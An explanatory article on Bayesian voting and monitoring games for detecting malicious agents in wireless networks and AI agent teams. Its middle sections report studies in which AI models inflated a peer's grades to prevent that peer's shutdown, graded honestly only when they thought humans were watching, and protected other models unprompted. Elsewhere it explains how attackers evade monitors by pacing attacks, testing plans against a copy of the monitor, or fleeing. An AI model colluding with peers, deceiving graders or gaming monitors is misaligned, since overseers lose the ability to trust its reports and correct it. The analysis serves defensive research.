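# Bayesian Games of Voting to Detect Malicious Agents

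## Private types, shared priors and reports that nobody can check

A Bayesian game models a decision in which the participants lack information about one another and act on probabilities instead. Engineers of wireless networks have used these games to study groups that must vote on whether one of their members is malicious. Each member knows its own intentions but not the others', and malicious members may vote too. The devices that watch for attacks sometimes miss them and sometimes raise false alarms. The same problem can now arise among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and often work in teams.

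In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) simulated a trading firm with twelve AI agents, among them analysts, researchers, a risk manager and a trader. In some runs they made the news analyst invent a corporate scandal, and the agents further down the line worked from its report. Afterwards each agent reviewed the session, wrote down what it had noticed about itself and its peers, questioned the others and voted in private on who had caused the failure. None of them had the correct result to compare with. When the agents voted without reading each other's assessments, they did better than a single outside evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test set, by up to 50 percentage points. When they read the assessments first, they tended to settle on the same culprit, often the wrong one.

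Those faults were planted, and no agent was trying to win the vote. A hostile news analyst could write a plausible account of its own conduct, blame a colleague and vote accordingly. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' counting rule gives the greatest weight to an agent that accuses itself, on the reasoning that an agent knows its own part best, but a saboteur is very unlikely to accuse itself. The other agents would then have only what the group's members say about each other.

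### Nature's lottery

Whether the other agents should accuse the analyst depends on what it wants, and what the analyst does depends on what it thinks they suspect. Each agent therefore needs an expectation about the others' payoffs, then an expectation about the others' expectations, and so on without end. In a group of ten, each agent would have to form nine first-order expectations and eighty-one second-order ones. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, John Harsanyi (1967) thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with games in which players don't know each other's payoffs.

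Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a move at the start of the game. "Nature", a fictitious player with no interests, holds a lottery that gives every player a type. A type describes everything private about a player: its payoffs and what it knows or believes about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. This turns incomplete information, where players don't know the rules, into imperfect information, where they know the rules but haven't seen an earlier move, much as a card player knows the deck but not the opponent's hand. Game theory already had tools for games of imperfect information.

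The known odds are the common prior. Players who share a prior can still hold different beliefs, because each combines it with private information. Suppose exactly one of five agents is malicious, and each is equally likely to be the one. Before the draw, everyone assigns each agent a 0.2 probability of being malicious. After it, a benign agent knows its own type and assigns 0.25 to each of the other four, while the malicious agent knows that the other four are benign. If nature instead draws every type independently, an agent learns nothing about the others from its own type, so it still assigns each of them 0.2. The calculations below use independent draws.

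### The vote as a game

Such votes first mattered in networks with no central station to decide which agents are malicious. The standard example is cars that exchange data on the road. A malicious car can send false readings to the car behind it and disrupt the distance between them, and the two may never meet again. Behfarnia and Eslami (2019), in *Misbehavior Detection in Ephemeral Networks*, point out that reputation systems suit these networks poorly because they need a history. Earlier researchers had therefore let neighbours vote on the spot, but several assumed that the first accuser was benign and the accused malicious. Behfarnia and Eslami dropped that assumption, since any node (the network term for an agent) can accuse any other. They also allowed for a malicious node that holds back its attack on a neighbour to win that neighbour's support later.

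Behfarnia and Eslami's version has the five parts of any Bayesian game. The players are the target and a benign agent who can vote; other agents, benign and malicious, vote at other stages. The target chooses whether to attack, and the voter chooses whether to vote or abstain. The target's type is malicious or benign. The prior, µ, is the probability that an agent is malicious before any observations, and Behfarnia and Eslami suggest setting it high in a crowded city and low in the countryside. The payoffs assign each player a number for every outcome, based on the gains or losses from an attack, the costs of watching and voting, and the harm a wrong verdict does to the group.

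Monitoring comes between the prior and the vote, and two more numbers describe it. The detection rate α is the chance that a monitor raises an alarm when there is an attack, and the false alarm rate β is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Let µ be 0.2, α 0.95 and β 0.05, and let q be the share of occasions on which a malicious agent attacks. Bayes' rule gives the belief after one alarm:

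P(malicious | alarm) = µ[qα + (1 − q)β] / (µ[qα + (1 − q)β] + (1 − µ)β)

If malicious agents always attack (q = 1), the numerator is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and false alarms about benign agents add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the denominator. An alarm therefore raises the belief that an agent is malicious from 0.2 to 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.013.

If malicious agents attack only 40% of the time, a malicious target sets off the monitor with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. An alarm is still strong evidence, raising the observer's belief that the target is malicious from 0.2 to 0.082/0.122, or about 0.67. Silence lowers it only to 0.118/0.878, or about 0.13. The monitor is as accurate as before, but silence is much weaker evidence because a malicious agent that is not attacking looks just like a benign one, and a better sensor would not change that.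 If the target decides afresh each period whether to attack, it takes about six silent periods in a row to lower the belief as far as one does when malicious agents always attack.

The observer cannot interpret its monitor's output without a belief about how malicious agents behave. When choosing how often to attack, those agents consider how observers will react.

### Strategies that hold each other in place

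An equilibrium closes this circle. A strategy in a Bayesian game states what a player would do as each of its possible types, including those it does not have, because the others must reckon with all of them. (The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that one could picture every type as a separate player, with the lottery deciding afterwards which of them actually plays.) A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no type gains in expectation by departing alone. In symbols, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action a:

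E[uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) | tᵢ]

Here u is the payoff, s the strategies, t the types of all players, and the subscript −i means every player except i. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (Harsanyi, 1968) showed that these points are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the game that begins with nature's lottery.

To illustrate what the definition requires, suppose one benign agent decides the vote alone and considers expelling an innocent peer three times as bad as keeping a saboteur. It should then convict only when its belief that the target is malicious exceeds 0.75. Suppose also that a saboteur loses much more from expulsion than it gains from an attack. If the voter convicts on every alarm, a malicious target does best not to attack. But then every alarm is false, the belief after an alarm stays at 0.2, and the voter should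 not convict. If the voter never convicts, a malicious target attacks every time, an alarm raises the belief to 0.83, and the voter should convict.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, but a pair of mixed strategies is, meaning that each side chooses at random with set probabilities. The malicious target attacks about 61% of the time, which makes the voter's belief after an alarm exactly 0.75 and leaves the voter indifferent between convicting and not convicting. The voter convicts on the share of alarms that makes the target indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Some attacks therefore go unpunished even when the monitor detects them, and with these payoffs, better reasoning by the voter would not prevent this.

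This definition is too weak when agents vote one after another. In games of complete information, the usual fix is to require sensible play from every later point onward. With hidden types, however, sensible play depends on what the players believe at that point, so the analyst must specify those beliefs too (Manea, 2010, *14.126 Game Theory*, MIT lecture notes). A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore consists of both strategies and beliefs. Each player acts optimally at every step given its beliefs, and updates them from the moves it observes, using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

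Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, because it would require dividing by zero. If nobody accuses anybody in equilibrium and one agent then does, the others may take the accuser for an honest witness or for a saboteur. If they would assume a saboteur, honest witnesses keep quiet, so the equilibrium without accusations persists.

Game theorists disagree about what a player may believe after seeing an unexpected move. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) sets out the competing definitions. In its example, three firms are all expected to invest, and the third sees the second hold back. Under sequential equilibrium, a strict and widely used definition, the third must treat this as an isolated slip and go on believing that the first invested. Merotto and Wolitzky's looser definition lets it suspect that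 the first held back too, for the same reason. The looser definition seems better suited to a group that fears agents will collude by backing each other's reports to defeat the check, because one agent's strange vote may well be a reason to doubt its neighbour.

### Inaccurate, dishonest, unverifiable

So far the voter has relied on its own monitor. But most of a group's evidence is testimony, and a report about a peer can be poor evidence for different reasons.

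A report can be inaccurate even when the agent doesn't intend to mislead. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents graded each other's answers, and their grades closely followed the true scores on two standard sets of questions. Yet the grades also shifted with the visible identity of the agent under review, the order of presentation and the severity of the judge. The model handles such errors with α and β.

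A grader can be dishonest. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a test in which a model grades another agent under a company policy of shutting down any agent that scores below a threshold. The agent's real performance is below that threshold, but some models inflated the grade. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), in some cases a grader pretended to mark accurately when it thought humans were watching and fudged the scores when it thought they were not. Better sensors do not prevent this, since the grader may already know how bad the work was.

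A report about a peer is unverifiable if nobody can check it against the truth when the group acts on it. Such a report may still be accurate and honest. The researchers in the grading test could expose the inflated scores because they knew the right ones, but a group voting on one of its own members doesn't have the right answer to compare with. A signature doesn't help much either. Behfarnia and Eslami assume that an authority has given every node a unique identity, so a voter knows who made an accusation but still not whether it is true.

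Behfarnia and Eslami conclude that a node should leave other nodes' votes out of its belief about the target and rely on its own detector. They argue that a voter does not know which of its peers are malicious or how the target behaved towards them. For the same reason, they use Bayesian Nash equilibrium rather than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a simplification, and how much information it loses depends on the attack rate. Using the same numbers as before, suppose benign agents vote as their monitors read, while malicious agents accuse every benign target and shield every malicious one. If malicious agents always attack, one accusation from a voter of unknown type raises the belief that the target is malicious from 0.2 to 0.44, so ignoring it loses a lot of information. At a 40% attack rate, the accusation raises the belief only to 0.25. Below about 28%, it lowers the belief, because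 a benign target is then more likely to be accused than a malicious one. A report that nobody can check can still carry information, but a listener has to know the voters' strategies to tell whether it should raise or lower the belief.

All these calculations depend on two assumptions. One is the common prior, which Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, recommended as the normal starting point while acknowledging that it does not fit every situation. The other is that everyone knows what each type wants: a benign agent prefers a correct verdict, and a malicious one prefers to escape detection or frame another agent. But in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model studied, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted in some way to protect another model without being given that goal. A voter that behaved this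 way would be hard to classify as either type.

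## Deciding whether to watch a peer

In the calculations so far, every voter had a monitor that was always on. In practice, monitoring takes energy or time. A battery-powered radio that listens to a neighbour uses energy it needs for its own traffic, and an AI agent that reads a colleague's logs delays its own work. So before a group has anything to vote on, each member has to decide how often to monitor its peers, and a malicious agent will plan its attacks around that decision.

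*A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks* (Liu, Comaniciu and Man, 2006) models this as a game between two nodes, a defender and a target. The defender is benign and chooses whether to watch the target for one round. The target can attack or behave if it is malicious, and always behaves if it is benign. Both choose at the same time, and the defender knows only the prior µ.

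### What a look costs and what it saves

An asset worth w is at stake. If an attack goes unnoticed, the attacker gains w and the defender loses w. If the monitor catches the attack, the gain and the loss change places. Attacking costs c_a and watching costs c_m. The rates α and β describe the monitor as before, and each false alarm costs the defender w. The average payoffs are then:

| Target | Defender watches | Defender does not watch |
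|---|---|---|
| Malicious, attacks | Target: (1 − 2α)w − c_a; defender: (2α − 1)w − c_m | Target: w − c_a; defender: −w |
| Malicious, behaves | Target: 0; defender: −βw − c_m | Both: 0 |
| Benign | Target: 0; defender: −βw − c_m | Both: 0 |

The factor 1 − 2α comes from averaging the attacker's payoff over the two outcomes of a watched attack. With probability 1 − α the monitor misses the attack and the attacker gains w, and with probability α the monitor catches it and the attacker loses w.

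If w is 4, both costs are 1, α is 0.95 and β is 0.05, an attacker gains 3 when nobody is watching and loses 4.6 on average when somebody is. The defender gains 2.6 by watching an attack, loses 4 by not watching one, and loses 1.2 by watching a peer that behaves. Charging the full w for a false alarm is harsh. It suits a defender that cuts off any peer that triggers an alarm better than one that only checks again.

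Suppose a malicious target is sure to attack. Watching brings the defender µ(2α − 1)w − (1 − µ)βw − c_m on average, and not watching brings −µw. Watching is better only if µ exceeds

µ* = (βw + c_m) / ((2α + β)w)

With these numbers, µ* is 1.2/7.8, or about 0.15. At a prior of 0.2, the defender loses an average of 0.44 a round by watching and 0.80 by not watching. At a prior of 0.1, it loses 0.82 by watching and 0.40 by not watching. The defender's best choice is then never to watch, even though it knows that one agent in ten is malicious and that every malicious agent attacks in every round. This is an equilibrium, since the attackers have no reason to stop attacking.

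The threshold µ* depends on the cost of watching relative to the asset's value. If the asset were worth 40 instead of 4, µ* would fall to about 0.04. Even if watching were free, false alarms would keep µ* at β/(2α + β), or about 0.026.

### Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs

Above the threshold, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium is again in mixed strategies. The reason is much the same as for the lone voter deciding whether to convict.

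Let q be the probability that a malicious target attacks and r the probability that the defender watches. The chance of an attack in any one round is then µq instead of µ, and the defender is indifferent between watching and looking away when µq equals µ*. The attacker is indifferent when its average payoff from attacking, w − 2αrw − c_a, equals the zero it gets from behaving. Hence

q = (βw + c_m) / ((2α + β)wµ)

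r = (w − c_a) / (2αw)

At a prior of 0.2, malicious targets attack about 77% of the time and the defender watches about 39% of the time.

The attack rate has to make the defender indifferent between watching and not watching, so it does not depend on the attacker's own cost c_a. Likewise, the watching rate has to make the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so it does not depend on the defender's cost c_m.

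Oddly, changing one side's cost changes only the other side's behavior. If the cost of watching halves, the defender still watches 39% of the time, but each malicious agent's attack rate falls from 77% to 45%. If the cost of attacking doubles, the attack rate stays the same, but the defender watches 26% of the time instead of 39%. Doubling the share of malicious agents to 0.4 halves the rate at which each one attacks, so the defender still meets an attack in 15% of rounds.

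A defender would do better if it could publicly bind itself to watching 40% of the time. No attack would then be worthwhile, and the defender would lose only 0.48 a round to watching and false alarms, compared with 0.62 in the equilibrium. But a defender facing no attacks is tempted to stop watching to avoid these losses, and an attacker who expects this won't believe the announcement.

Deterrence also has a floor. If α is below (w − c_a)/(2w), which is 0.375 here, an attack pays even under constant watching.

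### Behaving well until the watching stops

Two agents that meet only once have no reputation to protect. Liu and colleagues also analysed a repeated version, in which the defender updates its belief about the target from round to round. To save resources, they proposed using a light monitor to estimate what the target is doing and a heavy one only as a last resort.

*Mitigating Misbehavior In Wireless Networks* (Wang, 2010) analyses a similar repeated game in more detail. In it, nodes forward each other's data packets, an attack succeeds only with some probability, and a node that behaves well uses energy c_F to forward a packet. If attacks always succeed and false alarms cause no loss, Wang's threshold is the same as Liu and colleagues'. The energy used in forwarding raises the watching rate because it makes attacking more tempting.

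In each round, Wang's equilibrium uses the mixed-strategy formula with the current belief in place of the prior. In the running example (still with no forwarding cost), one alarm raises the defender's belief that the target is malicious from 0.2 to 0.79. A malicious target responds by cutting its attack rate from 77% to about 20%, so the defender's estimate of the chance of an attack in the next round is still 15%. Even a defender that was certain that the target was malicious would face attacks in 15% of rounds.

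A clean report is more dangerous for the defender. If it watches for one round and the monitor stays silent, its belief that the peer is malicious falls from 0.2 to 0.06, below the threshold of 0.15, so it stops watching. In Wang's model, a defender that isn't watching doesn't update its belief, even when it suffers damage, so after one silent round the attacker could attack unwatched from then on. Wang's formula does not cover this case, since below the threshold it gives an attack probability greater than 1. A light monitor that never switches off would help, because the defender's belief could still rise again.

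A malicious agent that cares at all about later rounds should behave in the first round. Attacking and behaving both bring it zero on average in that round, but behaving gives it a 37% chance of a clean report, against 2% if it attacks, and after a clean report it can collect 3 in every round. Wang's equilibrium conditions leave out this motive because they compare payoffs one round at a time. A defender that accounts for it should expect both types to behave early on, and so should reduce its belief that the peer is malicious by much less after a clean report.

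The attacker also lacks information it needs, because it can't see how suspicious the defender is. *A game theoretic approach to detect and co-exist with malicious nodes* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) therefore gives the malicious node a belief about the defender's belief. When the node is caught attacking, it learns that the defender was watching and is now more suspicious. When it behaves, its payoff is the same whether or not the defender was watching, so it can't tell. In the simulations in Wang's dissertation, a node that reasoned this way attacked more often than the basic equilibrium prescribes during the first few rounds and less often afterwards, and the defender took longer to identify it. A simpler strategy, attacking every time until suspicion reaches some level and then stopping, helped the defender because it exposed the node quickly and left it dormant.

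In the simulations, defenders also took longer to identify nodes whose attacks did more damage. In equilibrium, a defender will watch for more damaging attacks even when they are rarer, so these nodes attack less often and leave less evidence.

### Keeping an agent known to be malicious

Wang, Chatterjee and Kwiat (2009) argued in *Coexistence with malicious nodes* that isolating a detected malicious node may not be worthwhile, and that regular nodes can coexist with it as long as it contributes more than it destroys. A malicious node that doesn't know its neighbour has identified it will keep forwarding packets as a disguise, which is useful in a network short of energy.

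Wang turns this into a running account, the coexistence index:

C = n_F c_F − n_A g_A

Here n_F is the number of packets the defender has seen the node forward, n_A is the number of attacks it has seen, and g_A is the loss from one attack. The defender isolates the node when C falls below a set level. C rises above its starting value only if attacks make up less than c_F/(c_F + g_A) of the node's actions. If the loss from an attack is 4 and a forwarded packet saves 1, the limit is 20%, and one attack cancels the credit from four forwarded packets. If the loss is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

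By this measure, the suspect in the running example is worth keeping. Once the defender is certain of the suspect's type, the suspect attacks in 15% of rounds, which leaves a surplus of about 0.23 a round. An agent still attacking at the initial rate of 77% would cause a loss of nearly 3 a round. In Wang's simulations, attackers cut their attack rates further after detection to avoid isolation, and the expected length of coexistence was hundreds of rounds. Coexistence lasted longer when attacks were more profitable, because the attackers then attacked less often.

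However, this account leaves out some costs, including the cost of watching. With a forwarding cost of 1, the equilibrium watching rate rises to 53%, so if each look costs 1, watching the agent would cost the defender more than twice the surplus. This does not show up in Wang's payoff table because the table counts each caught attack as a gain of g_A for the defender, while the index counts the same attack as a loss of g_A. Counting it as a loss seems right for an agent that stays in the group whatever it does, because catching the attack no longer stops anything.

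The index also omits the effect of the node's vote. When a group votes on who is malicious, an agent that the others keep for its work can go on accusing benign peers and shielding malicious ones, and a packet count doesn't measure that damage. Coexistence therefore makes most sense where the group can use an agent's work and ignore its vote.

### Attack and flee

The case for patience also assumes that the suspect stays in one place. In *Attack and Flee*, Li, Yang and Wu (2010) studied mobile networks in which a malicious node can move to another neighbourhood, where nobody has watched it yet. The regular nodes update their beliefs as before, while the malicious node decides when to leave by weighing the risk of being caught.

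Wang treats a node as detected once the defender's belief passes 0.99. In the running example, the belief starts at 0.2 and takes four alarms in a row to pass this threshold, rising to 0.79, 0.94, 0.985 and then 0.996. The attacker can track the belief from its own losses and leave after the third alarm, and its new neighbours start again at 0.2.

If a suspect can flee, a defender that waits for near-certainty will often find it gone. The defender therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence, although it will then expel more innocent agents. The alternative is to make fleeing less attractive. Permanent identities, which Behfarnia and Eslami assume for their cars, would do this, but only if the old neighbours' suspicions were passed on to the new ones, who cannot verify them. Without such records, every encounter between cars that never meet again already lets a malicious car attack and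 flee with no penalty for moving.

### When nobody knows how good the monitor is

In all these games, both sides know α and β, and the rates are fixed. This is a fair approximation for a radio link, since an engineer can send test packets and count the errors. Among AI agents, the monitor is often another language model that reads the target's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. Its detection rate depends on what it is looking for. A deleted database is easier to notice than a slightly slanted summary, so an attacker that can choose between them also chooses α. The rates also change whenever someone replaces the monitor's or the target's model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster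 than they had expected.

The equilibrium is sensitive to changes in the detection rate, α, and the false alarm rate. At a prior of 0.2, watching stops being worthwhile if the detection rate drops below about 0.73 or the false alarm rate rises above about 0.16. Smaller errors also do harm when the defender doesn't know about them. If it believes that α is 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8, it will watch 39% of the time, but it would need to watch 47% of the time to deter attacks. A malicious agent that knows the true figure gains about half a unit per attack, so it attacks in every round.

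The defender can test its monitor by staging attacks, but this measures the detection rate only for attacks the defender thought of. A malicious agent with a copy of the monitor can use it to test the attacks it plans to carry out.

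## Deciding whether to vote against a suspect

An agent that has caught a peer attacking still has to decide whether to vote against it. Voting takes time or uses up a limited allowance, and it may provoke the target's allies. If the group expels a saboteur, every honest member benefits, including those who didn't vote, so each would rather leave the voting to the others. The first voting games for short-lived networks dealt only with this free-rider problem. In them, everyone who can vote already knows the target is guilty.

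### Who pays to remove a known attacker

In *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) modelled cars that each have a limited stock of temporary certified identities, and measured all costs in identities. A car that has detected an attacker can abstain at no cost, vote at a small cost v, or sacrifice itself at a cost of 1, which cancels both its own identity and the attacker's. One sacrifice or n votes revoke the attacker, meaning that its neighbours ignore it until a central authority can rule. If the attacker is not revoked, the attack costs every player c. The cars move one after another, and each sees the earlier moves.

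In an example with three cars and two required votes, an attack causes a larger loss than a vote but a smaller loss than a sacrifice. The third car will vote if exactly one vote has been cast, since it then loses v instead of c. The second car knows this, so if the first has abstained, it votes and relies on the third to cast the second vote. The first car foresees this and abstains. If the attack causes a larger loss than a sacrifice, every car waits and the last one sacrifices itself.

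The last players are therefore always left to do the work, and in traffic they may have driven away by then. When Raya and colleagues simulated this version, the cars revoked nobody. The researchers then let the cost of the attack grow with every stage, which gives early players a reason to act. With their simulation values (0.02 for a vote and 0.1 for each further stage of attack), voting has a lower cost than a sacrifice as long as no more than ten votes are missing and enough voters remain.

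Raya and colleagues chose the required number of votes, n, by minimising n + M/n. The first term is the time the group needs to collect the votes, and the second is the number of honest cars that M colluding attackers could revoke. The minimum is at n = √M, so the best number for nine attackers is three. In their simulation of 303 cars in Manhattan, one vote was usually best. Their protocol removed attackers faster and more reliably than a fixed requirement of five votes, but the five-vote rule protected honest cars better when there were few attackers.

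Two years later, Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, in *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, had all the cars decide simultaneously, because checking each other's signed votes in sequence might take longer than the cars stay in range. They also added rewards. When the cars reconnect with the central authority, every few hours or days, the authority checks the accusation, rewards those who helped to revoke a real attacker and can punish false accusers. If the reward for a vote exceeds its cost, including the risk of retaliation, every car votes. Otherwise there are many equilibria, and in each one either a single car sacrifices itself or just enough cars vote. Every car computes all the equilibria and picks the one with the lowest total cost to the group.

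In simulations by Bilogrevic and colleagues, each vote left the voter with a loss of 0.1 after the reward, and a sacrifice caused the group as much loss as two and a half votes. Under majority voting, groups of up to three cars therefore voted, while larger groups relied on one car's sacrifice. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the voter's record in earlier revocations. Larger groups then needed fewer votes because they were more likely to include a few cars with good records.

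The authority in this scheme has a lot to do, and its procedures are still unsettled. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann et al., 2024) describes current standards for vehicle networks as vague about how revocation should work.

### The objection about detection errors

Both games assume that detection has already succeeded. Liu, Chiang and Hu (a different Liu from the author of the watching game) objected to this in 2010. According to Behfarnia and Eslami, they criticised the assumption of complete information and proved that a group may be unable to identify the target unless it accounts for false positives and false negatives. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes their other main point, that an honest majority among nearby cars is less likely than earlier researchers had supposed. An attacker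 that controls a local majority can have honest cars removed. A car can also vote several times by using several of its temporary identities at once, and the survey concludes that the identity system has to prevent this.

Raya and colleagues found that detector error rates of around 1% could remove many honest cars. Their cars broadcast a message every 0.3 seconds. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, an honest car triggers a false alarm in each listener about every 30 seconds, and it is soon removed if only one vote is required. They therefore set the error rate at one in ten thousand, reasoning that a car could wait for several bad messages before accusing another. But they left false positives out of the formula for the number of votes.

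As a rough example, suppose that 8 of 40 cars are malicious, that the target is innocent, and that each of the other 31 honest cars watches it with a false alarm rate of 5%. If one vote is enough to convict, the honest cars alone convict the target about 80% of the time. If five votes are required, they do so about 2% of the time, but the eight malicious cars can convict it by themselves. To keep the risk at 2% when all eight lie, the group has to require 13 votes. Convicting a real attacker then takes at least 13 honest votes, and each voter has to find voting worthwhile even though it is unsure of the target's guilt.

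### The local voting game, stage by stage

Behfarnia and Eslami built their game for this situation. The game starts when one node broadcasts the identity of a target. The neighbours then announce their decisions one at a time, and each decision is one stage of the game. A benign node that hasn't watched the target abstains. One that has watched compares what it expects to gain from voting and from abstaining. If it decides to vote, it votes "malicious" if it saw an attack and "benign" if it didn't. Malicious nodes vote against benign targets and in favour of malicious ones.

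The vote ends when one side reaches n_th votes, and the group has then identified the target correctly or incorrectly. If neither side reaches n_th votes, the target's type remains undecided.

At stage k, the voter estimates p_k, the chance that the group will reach the correct verdict. If the correct side still needs n_r votes and n_l nodes have yet to speak, then

p_k = Σ C(n_l, i) p_sⁱ (1 − p_s)^(n_l − i), summed from i = n_r to n_l

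This is the chance that at least n_r of the remaining nodes vote correctly, when each does so with probability p_s. Behfarnia and Eslami set p_s = λ(1 − µ)αP_m, the chance that a node is still in range (λ), is benign (1 − µ), is watching the target (P_m) and detects it (α).

In the paper's example, three nodes remain and each votes correctly with probability 1/3. If one more vote is needed, p_k is 0.70; if three are needed, it is 0.04. δ is the amount by which one correct vote raises p_k, which is the chance that this vote decides the outcome. It is 0.30 when one vote is needed, 0.44 when two are and 0.22 when three are.

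With µ = 0.2, α = 0.95, P_m = 0.75 and every node in range, p_s is 0.57. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every watcher votes and that a malicious target has attacked each of them. If the target attacks only 40% of the time, about 25% of the remaining nodes will have grounds for a correct vote, even if nobody abstains.

### What a vote earns

The payoffs have an individual part and a group part. The individual part comes from the watching game and contains the asset w, the cost of watching c_m, the cost of attacking c_a and the monitor's two error rates. The group part is new and contains the cost of a vote c_v, a reward or penalty based on b, and the loss from a wrong verdict (c_gm if the target is malicious and c_gb if it is benign).

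Behfarnia and Eslami scale the reward by p_k. A node that votes after an attack receives p_k·b if the group gets the verdict right, so its expected reward is p_k²b. A node that abstains after an attack pays (1 − p_k)b if the group gets it wrong. If a malicious target has deliberately spared the node, a vote would support the attacker, so the incentives are the other way round. With L for the expected loss from a wrong verdict and G = p_k² + (1 − p_k)², the group payoffs for a node that has watched are:

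| Target | Vote | Abstain | Advantage of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, attacked the voter | p_k²b − c_v − L | −(1 − p_k)²b − L | Gb − c_v |
| Malicious, spared the voter | −(1 − p_k)²b − c_v − L | p_k²b − L | −Gb − c_v |
| Benign | p_k²b − c_v − L | −(1 − p_k)²b − L | Gb − c_v |

G is 1 when the outcome is certain either way and falls to 0.5 when p_k is 0.5, so a fixed reward gives nodes the least incentive to vote when the outcome is most uncertain. With b = 1.5 and c_v = 1, a node that has seen an attack votes if p_k is below about 0.2 or above about 0.8, and abstains in between.

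The group's loss L disappears from the last column because it is the same whether the node votes or abstains. The table uses the same p_k for both choices, which leaves out the vote's own effect on the verdict, so in the game as written only b can make anyone vote. The omitted effect is large. With δ at 0.44 and a group loss of 4, a correct vote saves the group about 1.8 on average. That is more than the voting cost of 1, so a node that cared about the group would vote without any reward.

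### The attack rate that leaves voters undecided

Behfarnia and Eslami prove two theorems about equilibria. The first gives conditions under which malicious targets always attack and benign watchers always vote. The reward must exceed 2c_v, which makes voting worthwhile even at p_k = 0.5, and the loss from failing to identify a malicious target, which the model counts as the target's gain, must be large:

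c_gm ≥ c_a + (2α − 1)w + δc_gm

With the paper's default values (c_gm = w = 4, c_a = 1, α = 0.95), the right-hand side is at least 4.6, so the condition fails. That leaves the second theorem's mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which a malicious target attacks with probability q and a watcher votes with probability s.

The formula for q is long, but it becomes simple when every benign node watches. The three rows of the table then have probabilities µq, µ(1 − q) and 1 − µ, and the average advantage of voting is

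Gb[1 − 2µ(1 − q)] − c_v

Setting this to zero gives

q = 1 − (1 − c_v/(Gb)) / (2µ)

For c_v = 1, µ = 0.2 and p_k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward b | Attack rate q |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 3.33 | 0 |

If the reward is below 2, no watcher votes, even if every malicious target attacks. If it is above 3.33, every watcher votes, even if no malicious target attacks. Between these values, a larger reward makes voting more attractive, so watchers remain undecided only if more of the malicious targets are hiding and a vote is more likely to be a mistake.

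Here, a larger share of malicious agents raises the rate at which each one attacks, whereas it lowered that rate in the watching game. The rate rises because µ(1 − q), the chance of meeting a malicious target that is not attacking, stays constant. At a reward of 3, the attack rate rises from 17% to 58% when µ goes from 0.2 to 0.4.

To avoid excessive rewards, Behfarnia and Eslami also propose a reward that varies with the state of the vote. A node that has detected something receives b₁ = c_v/G, and one that hasn't receives b₂ = c_v/((1 − 2µ)G). When p_k is 0.5, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 3.33; when p_k is 0.25 or 0.75, they fall to 1.6 and 2.67. With full monitoring and these rewards, the formula gives an attack rate of zero. They call this the most desirable outcome for a designer but concede that it requires a complex system whose rewards change at every stage. The malicious agents would also all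 remain in the group, unidentified and still able to vote.

### Forty simulated nodes

Behfarnia and Eslami simulated 40 nodes in a 625 by 625 metre square and averaged 100 runs for each setting. By default, 20% of the nodes were malicious, benign nodes watched with probability 0.75, malicious nodes attacked 40% of the time, the reward was 3, and voting, watching and attacking each cost 1.

In one experiment they raised the attack rate to 70% and varied the reward. The results fell into four regions:

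- With the smallest rewards, most votes ended undecided because too few nodes took part.
- As the reward grew, undecided votes dropped sharply, and correct verdicts outnumbered wrong ones.
- In the third region, correct verdicts rose slightly further. Behfarnia and Eslami recommend setting the reward here.
- With the largest rewards, wrong verdicts increased and overtook undecided ones.

Too large a reward does harm, as the expected numbers of votes show. If the target is malicious, there are seven other malicious nodes and 32 benign ones, 24 of which are watching. At an attack rate of 70%, about 16 of the watchers get an alarm and eight don't. If only those with an alarm vote, the vote is about 16 to 7 against the target. If the reward is large enough that all 24 vote, the eight without an alarm side with the target, and the result narrows to about 16 to 15.

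A node casts these wrong votes because it can't tell a malicious target that hasn't attacked it from a benign one, and benign targets are more common. Behfarnia and Eslami instead say that a large reward makes voting more profitable than abstaining, even against a malicious target that hasn't attacked the node. But under their own payoffs, voting against such a target always earns Gb + c_v less than abstaining, and this gap grows with the reward.

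Raising the attack rate generally increased correct verdicts, since aggressive attackers are easier to identify. Wrong verdicts were most common at an attack rate of about 10% when a tenth of the nodes were malicious, and at about 40% when a fifth were. Behfarnia and Eslami infer that malicious nodes become more aggressive as their number grows. The formula for q also suggests this, but the simulation can't show it because the attack rate was an input.

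They also varied n_th, the required number of votes. With µ at 0.2, undecided outcomes became the most common once n_th reached 23, because nearly all of the about 24 benign nodes watching at any time would have had to vote.

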